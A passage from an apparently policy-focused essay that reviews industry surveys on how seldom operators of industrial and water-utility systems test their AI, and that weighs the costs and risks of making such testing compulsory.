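The respondents were also probably not a random sample. Takepoint Research's *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026) was an anonymous web form that took four or five minutes and offered early access to the results. People who already care about AI security were more likely to fill it in, so testing could be even rarer among operators in general. The survey's announcement gives no sample size, and even with 200 randomly chosen respondents, the 7.6% would have a margin of error of almost 4 percentage points. Nozomi Networks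 and BlastWave, which both sell OT security products, sponsored the survey with the trade publication Industrial Cyber.

The first six of the survey's twelve questions concerned AI that defends industrial networks, not AI that monitors tanks or fences. The question about confidence covered any AI used in OT, but some respondents may have had only a tool that detects hackers in mind and never have examined the model that forecasts demand. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence that well-tested protection is uncommon, but a poor basis for estimating precisely how uncommon.

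A survey by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, gives similar evidence about OT security in general. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren't so sure* (2026) reports that 14% of the security leaders who answered had routine technical validation, such as red teaming or searching their networks for intruders. Another 43% described this work as ad hoc or missing major elements. SANS warns that it surveyed fewer leaders than the 696 practitioners in its main sample. If so few routinely test their conventional systems, it is unlikely that many more routinely test their AI systems.

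### How much AI there is to test

Surveys give very different figures for how much AI operators use, but they ask different questions, so the figures can both be true. *Cybersecurity is now the price of admission for industrial AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a Cisco survey of more than 1,000 decision-makers in industry, utilities and transport, in which 61% were actively deploying AI at scale. *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a Palo Alto Networks survey of more than 1,600 leaders, in which only 19% used AI in four or more areas of their operations.

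Survey results also differ when the questions are similar, which makes wording a less convincing explanation. Takepoint found that 33.8% of its respondents used AI to detect threats to OT, while Trend's *Honeywell* gives 72%, citing a Honeywell report. All four surveys have commercial sponsors, and each sponsor may reach a different set of customers. None of these figures is a reliable estimate of the share of infrastructure that uses AI.

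For testing, how much authority operators give their AI matters more than how many operators use it. Another SANS survey found that 37% of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 26% of operational AI deployments could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. For another 26%, respondents did not know whether the AI could do so.

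An operator may not know whether its AI can send commands, because such a system can involve an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor, and none of them documents what the combination can do. Without knowing this, the operator cannot write a sound threat model. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey, recommends checks between the AI and the controller that reject values outside the equipment's limits and cap how fast a value may change. Testers can try these checks by sending a forbidden value from the AI's account to a controller on a test bench.

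This survey also has a commercial connection, since the SANS Institute presented it with OPSWAT, a security vendor. But answering "unsure" does little to make anyone look good, so the finding is more credible than a claim that buyers need a particular product.

### The case for compulsory testing

If the water utility saves money by not testing its detector, its customers bear much of the risk. They usually cannot switch to another water company or judge the utility's AI themselves. This is the usual justification for safety rules, and the low rates of testing suggest that advice alone has not been enough.

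In a survey of 600 security professionals in UK infrastructure, 35% named regulation as the main driver of their spending, up from 26% a year earlier, according to Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*. Bridewell commissioned the survey and benefits from such spending because it sells security services.

Some evidence also links regulation to better outcomes. In its 2025 survey, the SANS Institute found that regulated sites had about as many incidents as other sites, but almost 50% fewer financial and safety impacts. This is a correlation, and regulated sites may be larger and better staffed. The finding also concerns OT security as a whole. Still, it is consistent with rules making operators better at containing attacks.

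A mandate could especially help small utilities when they buy AI. One small customer cannot persuade a large vendor to provide a test copy or give notice of updates, but the vendor would have to offer both if every customer needed them by law.

### The case against it, and a narrower rule

Much of the cost of testing does not depend on a utility's size. Suppose a reasonable programme costs $150,000 a year, including part of an engineer's time and an outside red team. That is 75 cents a year per person for a utility that serves 200,000 people, and $50 for one that serves 3,000. To avoid the expense, the small utility might switch off a detector that was doing more good than harm.

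Utilities could reduce this cost by sharing the work. If 200 utilities use the same product and $120,000 of the programme pays for tests that are identical for all of them, each could pay $600 for those tests and $30,000 for tests of its own site. The small utility's cost would fall to about $10 per person. That is still a lot for a utility with old pipes to replace, but the objection would then be more about how to organise testing than whether to require it.

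Operators cannot quickly solve the staff shortage with money. In the 2026 SANS survey, 68% of organisations said that losing one or two key people would delay or seriously endanger their OT security and incident response, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026). The same people would probably have to run the AI tests. If a testing mandate took them away from patching controllers or practising for an outage, it could make the plant less safe.

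Compulsory testing can also encourage operators to choose easy tests so that they pass. Suppose a regulator requires detectors to catch 95% of planted faults. One utility plants 100 easy faults, catches 98 and passes. Another plants the same 100, with the same result, but adds 20 difficult faults and catches 8 of them. Its total is 106 of 120, or 88%, so it fails, although it has learned more about its detector's weaknesses. A rule that set only the number of tests would have a similar flaw, since an operator could meet it by repeating an easy test 50 times. The regulator would also have to define "continuous", a term whose meaning practitioners at NIST's workshops had not settled.

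Tests also put operations at risk, and some operators are badly prepared for a test that goes wrong. Only 15% of the practitioners SANS surveyed said their critical processes could run safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. But every security leader who answered expected the plant to keep running if attackers took over the office network. Requiring live attacks on AI at a plant with an untested fallback would be reckless.

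These objections are strong against a uniform rule for all AI, but weaker against a narrow one. A regulator could start with AI that can send commands to equipment or whose failure could injure people. It could first require the operator to establish what the AI can control and to practise running without it. Both steps are useful even if no AI test follows, and neither needs a machine learning specialist. The regulator could then require repeated test attacks on the AI, on copies where possible, with a new round after each retraining.

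The regulator could discourage easy tests by letting outside testers choose some of the cases and by judging operators on how quickly they contain the problems found. A utility that reported a failed test and had someone reading the tank gauge the next day would then be in a better position than one that had never found a problem.
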